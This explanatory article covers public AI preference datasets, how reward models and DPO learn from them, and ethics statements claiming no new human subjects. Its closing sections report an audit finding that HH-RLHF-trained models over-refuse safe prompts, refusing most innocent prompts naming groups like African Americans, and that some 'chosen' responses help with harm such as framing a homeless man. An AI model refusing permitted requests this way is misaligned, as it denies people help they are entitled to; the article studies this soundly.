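# Public human preference datasets in AI alignment research, and the ethics of using no new human or animal subjects

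## What are preference datasets, and what does it mean to use no new subjects?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts to an AI model, each with two or more responses and a record of which response somebody judged better. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, use these datasets to train and test language models. Anyone can download many of the datasets. Papers that rely on them often include a short ethics statement that the research used only public data and involved no new human or animal subjects. Readers need to know what the records contain and how researchers use them to evaluate that statement.

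The basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on the mathematics of the subject, illustrate the form with a student who owes a professor some work. A pair along the same lines looks like this:

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | My professor has emailed to ask where my late assignment is. What should I write back? |
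| Chosen response | Apologise, give the reason in a sentence, and name a date. For example: "Dear Professor Hale, I am sorry my essay is late. I was ill last week and will hand it in on Friday." |
| Rejected response | Tell her you were busy. Late work is part of her job. |

The record contains only these three fields, without a reason for the choice or, in many datasets, any information about who made it. Real files use the same format. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a paper on preference training, lists the three fields for HH, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements from the AI company Anthropic, and gives its size as 169,000 pairs.

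Researchers collect preference data because it is hard to write down a rule for good answers. For the email above, the reply should be polite without grovelling, honest, short and specific about the date, but those criteria don't help much with the next prompt, which may be about tax or a rash. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that nobody can write a clear loss function (the formula that measures how wrong a model is during training) for what people want from an answer. But people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, and most readers could pick the better reply to the professor in a few seconds.

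As Lambert points out, "chosen" means only that a response is better than the alternatives on the screen. Both responses may be correct, or both wrong, and a model can still learn something from the comparison.

### Rankings and ratings

Annotators, some paid and some volunteers, make the judgements. They can rate each response by itself, say from 1 to 5, or rank responses to the same prompt. Lambert calls the choice between ratings and rankings the largest decision in collecting the data, and reports that common practice is to train on rankings.

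Ratings can be converted into pairs after they are collected. In UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, the highest-rated response to each prompt was paired with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. This doesn't require anyone to compare the two side by side, and the resulting pair doesn't show whether the ratings were 5 and 4 or 5 and 1.

Rankings lose information too. Annotators often answer on a graded scale, such as a five-point one that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Researchers then usually keep only which response the annotator preferred, so a slight preference for A looks the same as a strong one in the training data.

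Some pairs in preference datasets are labeled without an annotator and record no person's preference, which matters when somebody asks whose data a study used. For a mathematics problem, a program can mark the correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. Lambert also describes asking a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", asking again without that condition, and labeling the first poem as the chosen response to the full request.

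### How a model learns from pairs

A reward model is a model that learns from preference pairs to give any response a number, its reward, which estimates how much people would like it. The link between the numbers and the recorded choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If responses A and B have rewards rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2.5 and B at 1.5. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model in effect predicts that A will win 73% of the time. The loss on a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all the pairs, and pairs with worse predictions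 have more influence on the adjustment. In this example, the loss is almost three times as sensitive to the gap if the annotator chose B as it is if the annotator chose A.

The Bradley-Terry formula is based on assumptions about how people choose. Zeng and colleagues derive it from an older theory of choice, which economists applied to questions such as how people travel to work. In this theory, each option has a fixed value, and the chooser perceives that value plus some random error and picks the option with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula.

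The formula's predictions depend only on the gaps between rewards. Adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a reward of 2.5 means nothing on its own. The formula also treats disagreement between annotators as noise. If 73 out of 100 annotators choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1, whether the annotators are firmly divided or all lean mildly towards A and sometimes waver, so a single reward model represents both cases the same way.

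Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a stand-in for the annotators. Developers usually start with a model already trained to imitate good written answers. This model generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also reduce each score by a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. A constant, β, scales the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

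Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Zeng and colleagues show the algebra. The penalised objective of RLHF has an exact best solution, and rearranging that solution expresses the reward gap through probabilities alone:

rA − rB = β × [ln(p(A)/q(A)) − ln(p(B)/q(B))]

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and q is the probability that the starting model gave it. The solution for a single response includes a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute, but that term is the same for A and B and cancels. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the loss works as before. With β at 0.1, a model that has made A 148 times likelier than it was at the start, and B 148 times less likely, has a gap of 1, and so once more 73% and a loss of 0.31. (The multiples are less wild than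 they look, since the probability of a whole response is a product over all its words.)

Neither method requires a researcher to meet an annotator. Annotators take part when somebody collects their judgements, and after that researchers only run computations on the recorded data. Reuse is also cheaper. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a commercial data vendor costs around $500,000, while a public dataset is free to download. So a great deal of alignment research uses other people's recorded choices, and researchers have to decide what to write about this in the ethics sections of their papers.

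### Three claims in one sentence

Papers usually declare briefly that they used no new subjects. *LSC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, lists three publicly available datasets and adds that "no human-subject data were collected". Some declarations also mention animals, whose use in research falls under separate rules.

Such a sentence can contain up to three claims: that the authors had no contact with any subjects, that the data were already available, and that the study therefore needed no ethics review. Authors often leave the third claim unstated, but *BSTabDiff* (2026), a paper on generating artificial data tables, says that its experiments use public datasets, "so IRB approval or equivalent human-subjects review is not applicable".

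An institutional review board, or IRB, is the committee that reviews research on human subjects at a US institution; other countries have research ethics committees. Under US rules, a living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information by interacting or intervening with them, or uses identifiable private information about them. Under the second criterion, someone can be a human subject without meeting the researcher, answering a questionnaire or being paid.

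Authors are well placed to report whether they contacted anyone and whether their data were public, but those facts don't establish whether a study needed review. That depends on what the data reveal about people, how the researchers use the data, and what their institution requires. A university may require researchers to submit every project that uses data about people, even if the data are public. A researcher there who skips this step can truthfully report no contact and public data, and still be wrong that no review was needed.

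The machine-learning field's own guidance allows for this. *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023), from NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, includes the example of a study that predicts people's health status from data about their contacts with people infected by COVID-19. NeurIPS expected an ethics board to have reviewed such work because of the prediction, whether or not the researchers had spoken to anyone.

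### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

Many of these statements now appear in a standard form because NeurIPS requires a checklist with every submission and rejects papers that omit it. Under its 2026 guidance, authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "n/a" and may add a sentence or two of justification. The answers appear with the published paper.

Item 14, on crowdsourcing and research with human subjects, covers whether the paper includes the full instructions given to participants, screenshots where relevant, and details of their pay. Item 15 covers whether the authors described the risks to participants, disclosed those risks to them, and obtained approval from an IRB or its equivalent. Under both items, the form defines "NA" as meaning that the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects. The general guidance is looser, and lets "NA" mean either that the question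 is not applicable or that the information is not available. Under that guidance, answering "no" or "n/a" is generally not grounds for rejection.

"NA" is a reasonable answer to item 14 from someone who downloaded a dataset, because they gave no instructions and paid nobody. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on preference training, gives this answer, explaining that it used existing preference datasets and involved no new crowdsourcing or human-subject studies.

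Item 15 is harder to answer. *Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?* (Taleb, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) compared a chemistry model's internal representations with people's judgements of odours, including ratings of 480 molecules by 55 participants. It answered "NA" to items 14 and 15, acknowledging that the datasets involve human subjects but explaining that "we did not collect those data" and that the datasets already had approval. *Personalized Decision Modeling* (2025) gives the same answer, though its justification begins by saying that the study "uses publicly available datasets involving human subjects". *SpeechDx* (2026), a benchmark for medical AI that works from speech, explains under item 14 that "human subjects protocols were handled by the original data collectors".

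The authors say plainly where the data came from, and an earlier review has some value because somebody considered the risks to the participants before the study began. But "NA" on the form is supposed to mean that there was no research with human subjects, and these authors justify it by saying that other people dealt with the subjects. The board that approved the earlier study had no chance to consider what the new authors planned to find out, unless its approval covered later uses.

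The conference's rules support both readings. In the code of ethics in its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) requires researchers to go through an IRB or similar process when a study involves "direct interactions" between participants and either the researchers or a technical system, so a study that only reuses data has nothing to submit. Yet the code's rules on data cover public datasets as well as internal ones. Authors must respect licences, limit the exposure of personal information and stop using datasets that their creators have withdrawn. NeurIPS also reminds authors that funders and research institutions may impose their own review requirements, so a study that correctly answers "NA" to the conference may still need a university's review.

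Alignment papers seldom involve anything as sensitive as medical recordings, and most of them may well have needed no ethical review. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), which models human preferences in Anthropic's HH data, lists "Not applicable" for both ethical approval and consent to participate. Consent did apply to the annotators when they made their judgments, but an ethics board would have little to review in a file of anonymous pairs.

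The case is less simple when a dataset records who made each judgement. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tried to undo the averaging in the Bradley-Terry model. They used two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, to fit a set of weights for each annotator, with one part shared by everyone and one part specific to that person. The Community Alignment sample covered 200 people, with a median of 225 pairs each. The personal parts added almost nothing to prediction, since removing them changed accuracy on unseen pairs by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the aim was still to learn about particular people from their recorded choices.

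Eldagla and colleagues make all three claims in their checklist: the paper "collects no new human data", the datasets were already public, and the answer to item 15 is "N/A" because "no human subjects research was conducted". They add that the work "incurs no additional risk to the people who contributed". They may be right about all of this, but concluding from public data that there were no human subjects also requires that nobody could work out who the annotators are, and the checklist answers don't establish that. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), an analysis of how citations affect which answers people prefer, comes closer to doing so. Its ethics statement also relies on the data being public, but adds that the datasets are anonymized and "contain no personally identifiable information", which a reader can check against the files.

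## What do the main public datasets contain, and how were they collected?

The judgements in public preference datasets come from paid annotators, volunteers, visitors to a website that compares chatbots, and Reddit users who upvoted comments without intending to train an AI model. The files have similar formats, but "chosen" may mean that a response is more helpful, that it is less harmful, that it scores well against several pages of guidelines, or just that one person liked it more. The datasets also differ a lot in how much information they include about the people who made the choices.

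### Paid annotators

OpenAI released an early preference dataset in 2020, with about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Contractors made the comparisons, and each record identifies the contractor by an anonymous code. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats the dataset as a forerunner because it covers only one task, and starts its history of general-purpose datasets with Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the volunteer project OpenAssistant.

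HH-RLHF is the full name of the HH dataset, and Anthropic collected its helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the procedure. For the helpfulness data, an annotator worked through these steps:

1. The annotator opened a chat window, read some brief instructions, and wrote a message asking the model for help with anything that it could do in text.
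2. Two responses appeared, from the same model or from two different ones.
3. The annotator chose the more helpful and honest response, on a scale that also recorded how strong the preference was.
4. The conversation continued from the chosen response. The annotator wrote another message and saw two more responses.

A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For the harmlessness data, annotators tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the *more* harmful response at each step, so anyone training a harmless model has to treat the annotator's pick as the rejected response. Bai and colleagues came to regret this design. They believe it made it difficult to train one model on both kinds of data, because the helpfulness conversations improved as they went along and the harmlessness ones got worse. They advised others to have annotators choose the better response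 throughout.

Anthropic mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but gave them some worked examples. In one, someone asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat, and the instructions mark down a response in which the AI claims to have a farm, several pets and a son. The instructions also asked annotators to click near the middle of the scale if two responses were equally good or bad. Bai and colleagues then left out every comparison in which annotators had chosen the weakest available preference, so many close calls are missing from the dataset.

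The responses came from a series of models. An early one with 52 billion parameters was used for 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. For the next 54,000 comparisons, nearly all about helpfulness, a reward model picked the best responses from a set of candidates, usually 16. The last 22,000 used models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF and updated roughly every week. Some annotators could edit responses in this last batch, so a few are partly human-written and are paired with the model's original.

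These rounded figures add up to 162,000. The usual figure for the published dataset is 169,352, which appears in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced Meta's Community Alignment dataset.

Anthropic recruited experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and others through the freelancing site Upwork. The number of annotators is less certain, but at an early stage about 20 people had produced around 80% of the data. Anthropic assessed these people mainly on how well they wrote, without checking whether their choices matched anyone else's, and built a group of about 30 "select" workers who regularly received tasks.

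Zhang and colleagues report 115 annotators in total and say that most of the choices came from a subset of 28. They seem to have misread a demographic survey in which Bai and colleagues list 115 general workers and 28 select workers in separate columns. The 28 can't be a subset of the 115, because two of the select workers were aged 18 to 24 and none of the general workers were. So 143 people seem to have answered the survey, and the total number of annotators is higher if anyone didn't respond.

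About 82% of the general workers and 68% of the select workers described themselves as white. Nobody can connect those answers to particular comparisons, because the survey was anonymous and the dataset doesn't record who made each one.

PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, has 166,800 pairs, about as many as HH-RLHF, but its annotators didn't chat with a model. Models wrote 78% of the prompts, based on examples of harmful requests in 19 categories such as cybercrime and animal abuse (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024, *PKU-SafeRLHF*). Three small models then wrote the responses. A team of 28 full-time annotators labelled each response as safe or unsafe, noted the kind of harm and its severity, and compared the responses in pairs.

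The annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately because the more helpful response can also be the more harmful one. In one published example, a user asks how to steal secrets from a government database, and both responses comply. The annotators marked response A as more helpful and response B as less harmful. They also made a single overall choice for the same pairs, so researchers can compare overall preferences with the separate judgments.

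It is harder to say whose judgements PKU-SafeRLHF records than it is for HH-RLHF. Zhang and colleagues reasonably list it among the datasets with human annotations, but the annotators made their decisions after reading labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4, along with its analysis. Ji and colleagues added GPT-4's suggestions because annotators in an earlier project had been inconsistent even after extensive training. GPT-4 was also the first to check finished work. It checked 20% of the labels in each batch and returned the batch if fewer than 80% passed. A human team and the researchers then checked smaller samples.

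NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, from March 2025, has only 40,476 samples, but three to five annotators judged each one. More than 6,400 people took part. Scale AI supplied annotators for general, scientific and coding questions, and Translated supplied them for 13 languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the scientific questions and experience as software engineers for the coding questions.

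NVIDIA took the prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real conversations with ChatGPT, so the dataset contains the words of people who never worked as annotators as well as the annotators' judgements. Wang and colleagues tried to filter out personal information before annotation began, and the guidelines required annotators to skip any prompt that still contained a real person's address, phone number or similar details. Annotators also had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset is of little use for teaching a model to answer questions in those areas.

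Annotators rated each of two responses from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and explained their helpfulness rating. They then compared the two on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero, and gave a short reason. They could use a search engine but not AI tools.

NVIDIA removed much of the disagreement when it combined the scores. For each pair, it kept the three scores that agreed best, averaged them and rounded the result. For example, scores of 2, 2, 3 and −3 become 2, because the first three average to 2.33, and the annotator who thought response 1 was much better has no effect. If even the closest three scores differed by more than 2 points, NVIDIA dropped the sample, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that some annotators had missed something. Scores of −1, 1 and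 1 average to 0.33, which rounds to a tie. Ties stay in the published data, though NVIDIA didn't train its own reward models on them.

This makes sense for teaching a model to write correct code, but it's a poor fit for research on how people differ. The annotators were also unevenly spread across 77 countries and regions. In the general subset, which is the largest, 85% were in the United States, Britain or Canada. The coding annotators were more spread out, with 25% in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

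The choice of vendor may also have affected the scores. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm preferences, near −2 or 2, while Translated's gave more hedged ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI's training encouraged strong judgements, but they add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the responses to them more alike.

### Datasets that record who chose

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues designed PRISM to capture disagreement among raters (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). They recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. They deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, and they linked every rating to a pseudonymous ID and a profile of the participant. An ethics board approved the study, and the participants gave informed consent.

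The first stage was a survey. Participants reported how familiar they were with language models and used sliders to rate the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. They wrote a short description of their values and, in their own words, instructions for an ideal AI model. They also gave their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, marital and employment status, and countries of birth and residence, but could decline to answer any of these questions.

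In the second stage, the participants talked to the models. Kirk and colleagues asked for six conversations from each person: two about anything at all, two about something important to the participant, and two about something that people in their community would disagree on. Each conversation went like this:

1. The participant chose one of these three types and wrote an opening message.
2. Up to four models responded, out of a pool of 21. The participant rated each response with a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores.
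3. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which now gave two responses to each message. The participant rated these as well, for at least one more turn.
4. At the end, the participant rated the winning model on the qualities from the survey, explained how much each had mattered to the choice, and wrote some comments about the conversation.

Kirk and colleagues collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses. If a participant rated four opening responses 83, 60, 60 and 22, those ratings convert into five preference pairs, because the two 60s tie. The slider takes more effort than a simple choice, and they acknowledge that it adds noise. Two people who think equally well of a response may also rate it differently, one giving it 60 and the other 75. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, partly so that people wouldn't just reward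 length. The responses are therefore much shorter than those in HelpSteer3-Preference.

PRISM includes samples from the United States and Britain that Kirk and colleagues matched, imperfectly, to census data on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies and set quotas so that no region would dominate. They report that the participants as a whole are still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

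PRISM is useful because of its profiles, which also make it more sensitive than a file of anonymous pairs. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to leave out names, addresses and emails. But if only a few participants came from one country, a participant's age, religion, job status and self-description could together narrow down who they are.

Meta's Community Alignment also links choices to individual annotators. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, versus 6 and 19 in PRISM.

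Annotators for Meta's Community Alignment dataset chose one of four responses and continued the conversation, for two to four turns in total. Meta supplied some of the opening prompts, and the annotators wrote the rest and all later messages. At least ten annotators judged the responses to each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can compare how different people judge the same responses. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. For the opening turn, Meta asked a model to write three responses that reflected different values and added an ordinary response as the fourth, because independently generated responses are often too similar to reveal what people disagree about.

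Zhang and colleagues describe Community Alignment as the first preference dataset, apart from one about safety, in which several annotators judged the same prompts. They also say that OpenAssistant was the only other multilingual one they knew of. They seem to have overlooked HelpSteer3-Preference, which has 8,063 multilingual samples, each judged by at least three annotators. Community Alignment has a stronger claim to be new in keeping the separate choices of ten or more people, each identified by a code, on the same prompt.

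The same paper includes a survey of 15,000 people, who are easy to confuse with the 3,603 Community Alignment annotators. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 prompts from a fixed set of 60 and chose among four prepared responses, without talking to a model. Zhang and colleagues used the survey to show how varied people's preferences are and then collected Community Alignment separately. The annotators were not a nationally representative sample, but Meta constructed subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, which cover 2,215 of them.

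OpenAI also published a dataset of public opinion in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible responses to contentious prompts, then compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The dataset is small for training data, but OpenAI collected it to find where the public disagreed with its rules.

### Volunteers and website visitors

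OpenAssistant was an open project in which volunteers wrote the prompts, wrote replies in the role of the assistant, and rated and ranked each other's replies. Companies usually pay for this work. More than 13,500 people took part, and the dataset, released in 2023, has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, although Zhang and colleagues note that English and Spanish dominate. Each message has a code for the volunteer who wrote it.

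Volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations in OpenAssistant, so a person may have written a "rejected" response, whereas in HH-RLHF it nearly always came from a model. People who volunteer to help build an open chatbot are also unlikely to be typical of those who will use one.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects judgements from anyone who visits its website. A visitor types a prompt, gets responses from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site then reveals the models' names and uses the votes to rank the models. Visitors have no guidelines to follow and bring their own questions, so the votes reflect what they wanted at the time, which may have been working code, a poem, or to see which model would swear.

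The site has released part of this data. A 2023 release contained 33,000 conversations from about 13,000 IP addresses, with a code in place of each user's name, and a 2025 release contained roughly 140,000 conversations. Researchers can use the codes to group one visitor's votes, but the site didn't ask users for profiles like those in PRISM, so researchers know very little about these people beyond what they asked.

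### Votes on Reddit

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,000 pairs of responses from 18 Reddit communities where people ask for advice or explanations on subjects such as cooking and law. Each prompt is a post, and the two responses are comments that other users wrote under it, not AI responses. The label comes from the comments' scores, which are roughly upvotes minus downvotes.

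A comment counts as preferred only if it has the higher score and was posted later, according to a copy of the dataset's description on the data-hosting site DagsHub. A higher score alone doesn't show that readers preferred a comment, since an earlier comment has more time to collect votes.

Suppose somebody asks how to stop rice from sticking. One comment appears at 9:00 and ends up with 40 points, and another appears at 11:00 and ends up with 65. SHP records the later comment as the chosen response because it scored higher despite two hours' less exposure. If the scores were reversed, the earlier comment might have scored higher because it was better or because more people saw it, so SHP would leave the pair out.

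Because the rule always chooses the later comment in a pair, an excellent answer posted straight away can never be preferred to a slower reply. Voters also may not have read both comments. Each score combines the votes of many people, some of whom may have upvoted a comment because it was funny, and the dataset doesn't show who voted or how many people did.

The commenters are easier to find than the voters because the dataset contains their own words, which anyone can search for on Reddit. They were not taking part in a study and received no instructions. Their comments were public, but this doesn't show whether they would have agreed to this use.

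### The figures side by side

| Dataset | Who judged | Recorded judgements | Languages | Number of people | Can a user of the data group one person's choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid annotators | 169,352 comparisons | English | Uncertain; 143 in a survey | No |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Paid annotators, with suggestions from GPT-4 | 166,800 pairs | English | 28 | No |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Paid annotators | 40,476 samples, each with 3–5 annotators | English and 13 others | Over 6,400 | No |
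| PRISM | Paid participants | 68,371 ratings, in 27,172 sets | 99% English | 1,500 | Yes, with a detailed profile |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators | 233,319 comparisons | 66% non-English | 3,603 | Yes |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 161,443 messages with ratings and rankings | 35 | Over 13,500 | Yes, for messages |
| Arena (2023 release) | Website visitors | 33,000 votes | Many, mostly English | About 13,000 internet addresses | Yes |
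| SHP | Reddit voters | 385,000 pairs | English | Unknown | No |

The third column mixes several units, so ranking the datasets by size can be misleading. A comparison in HH-RLHF is a choice between two responses. In Community Alignment it's usually a choice among four, which gives three pairs if the chosen response is paired with each of the others. That probably explains why Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 225 pairs per person in their sample, when the median annotator made 67 comparisons. Each sample in HelpSteer3-Preference represents the work of at least three people.

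The number of annotators is a poor guide to how evenly they contributed. About 20 annotators contributed most of the early HH-RLHF data, so a reward model trained on it learned largely from their preferences.

Licences also vary. HH-RLHF (MIT) and OpenAssistant (Apache 2.0) allow commercial use with few restrictions. HelpSteer3-Preference also allows commercial use if users credit NVIDIA. PKU-SafeRLHF allows only non-commercial use, so a university can train on it but a company can't put it into a product.

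A licence for the whole dataset depends on the rights to everything in it. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA didn't want any ChatGPT text in the data, so they replaced ChatGPT's replies in the older conversations with new ones from other models. They also needed a contract to publish responses from two of Mistral's models. The licence covers what researchers may do with the data, but they have to look elsewhere to find out what the annotators and prompt writers agreed to.

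### What companies keep private

According to Ji and colleagues, even the larger public datasets are small compared with those that commercial developers have built. Outsiders know little about the commercial datasets. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model (one whose weights anyone can download) comes with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases of human data for open models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets.

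Some of the secrecy is commercial, since good preference data is expensive and competitors want it. Some of it comes from the vendors. Lambert warns that their standard contracts often prohibit the buyer from releasing the data, in fine print that is easy to miss. A research group could buy a dataset intending to share it, then discover that it can't. HelpSteer3-Preference shows that a buyer can get other terms, since it was released publicly even though most of its annotators worked through Scale AI, one of the big vendors.

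Private data is also collected differently from public data. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, the vendor delivers a batch every week for six weeks. The developer uses the early batches to correct the instructions, and expects to throw much of that data away. Later batches ideally contain responses from the latest version of the developer's own model, so the annotators judge the mistakes it currently makes. Meta went through 14 such stages for Llama 2, released in 2023. Somebody who downloads HH-RLHF today gets judgements of models from 2022, and can't ask the annotators anything.

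Companies also collect preferences from their customers. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses to choose between, and image generators such as Midjourney can learn from which pictures a user selects. Lambert notes that, depending on the product, a company may train on these choices or only use them to compare its models. The balance between human judgements and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown.

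When Bai and colleagues released their helpfulness data in 2022, they hoped that publishing such datasets could become standard practice for people working on safe AI. Four years later, Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF don't collect human judgements and instead use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model to avoid building a dataset from scratch.

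## How reliable are the recorded judgements?

People who have read through public preference datasets have found that the chosen response is often not clearly better than the rejected one, although researchers who reuse the data usually assume it is. Sometimes both responses were bad, and sometimes annotators favoured the longer answer or the one that agreed with them. Often, two careful people wanted different things from a response.

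### The "harmless" responses in HH-RLHF

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited HH-RLHF by hand in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then labelled about 4,200 responses, a random tenth of those the dataset records as more harmless.

| Label | What the model does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declines for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
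| Unhelpful | Produces nonsense, repeats the question or says it doesn't understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Goes along with the request, or gives a harmful opinion about a group | 43.7% |

Most of this comes from how the task was set up, not from annotators' mistakes. Annotators picked the more harmful of two responses, and the other was recorded as "chosen" even if nobody thought it was good. In one pair, a user who claims to be a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man. The chosen response is "Don't you have any homeless friends you can choose from?" The other suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. An annotator can compare these two correctly and still produce a training example in which the model helps to frame somebody.

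Bai and colleagues deliberately left harm undefined because they wanted varied conversations. Some annotators asked about violent crime, while others tried to provoke the model by asking what it would write in alphabet soup, or whether time only flows forward. The dataset doesn't record severity, so a comparison about alphabet soup counts as much in training as one about violent crime. Chehbouni and colleagues blame the missing definition for much of the problem. A definition would have excluded the alphabet soup question, but it wouldn't have helped with the detective example, where both responses are plainly harmful. For that pair, annotators needed a way to record that neither response was acceptable.

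Some later datasets include a separate safety label for each response. In BeaverTails, an earlier project from the group behind PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators labelled 45% of the preferred responses as harmful. Harmful preferred responses are about as common there as in HH-RLHF, but researchers can use the labels to filter those pairs out.

The researchers who ran the audit did the labelling themselves and labelled each conversation once, then labelled 400 of them again. Cohen's kappa between the two rounds was only 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The totals were similar, with 184 and 183 conversations labelled unhelpful, 162 and 170 harmful, and 54 and 60 acceptable. The second set of figures adds up to 413, so at least one of them is wrong. The overall shares are therefore more trustworthy than the label on any single conversation.

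### What models learn from it

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained models on three versions of the data: the helpfulness pairs alone, the full dataset, and a filtered copy without any pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They used older models without extensive safety training so they could attribute any refusals to HH-RLHF. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, then trained it with DPO.

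The results were tested on XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones, with 25 responses generated for each prompt.

| Model | Training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
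| | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The full dataset teaches models to refuse, but some of these refusals reflect confusion. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". When they asked the fully trained Pythia model how to terminate a contract, it apologised and said it didn't understand the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of responses from the fully trained GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.1% for the helpfulness-only version. One would expect this difference if nearly half of the "harmless" examples show a model failing to answer.

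Refusal rates also differed between demographic groups. The researchers took 25 safe and 25 unsafe prompts about demographic groups and inserted each of the 50 identity terms in turn. GPT-2 Large, trained on the full data, refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". In HH-RLHF, "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness prompts. This probably explains the difference, because a model can learn to treat a group's name alone as a warning sign.

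The filtered data gives this explanation some support. Removing about 4% of the training pairs cut GPT-2 Large's refusals of safe prompts by more than ten points, and refusals fell for almost every identity term. But Pythia's refusals of safe prompts rose slightly, and the researchers didn't try removing a random 4% for comparison.

Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 papers that cite Bai and colleagues, selected by Google Scholar's relevance ranking, and excluded four that they couldn't access or that barely discussed the work. Fewer than half were about safety. Only 16 papers in their table used the dataset, and half of those used it to test optimisation methods. About half of the papers surveyed mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often treating it as unavoidable. Chehbouni and colleagues object that some of the lost helpfulness comes from poor data. For example,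 a model that refuses an innocent question because it contains the word "Muslim" is less helpful without making anyone safer.

### Do annotators reward agreement?

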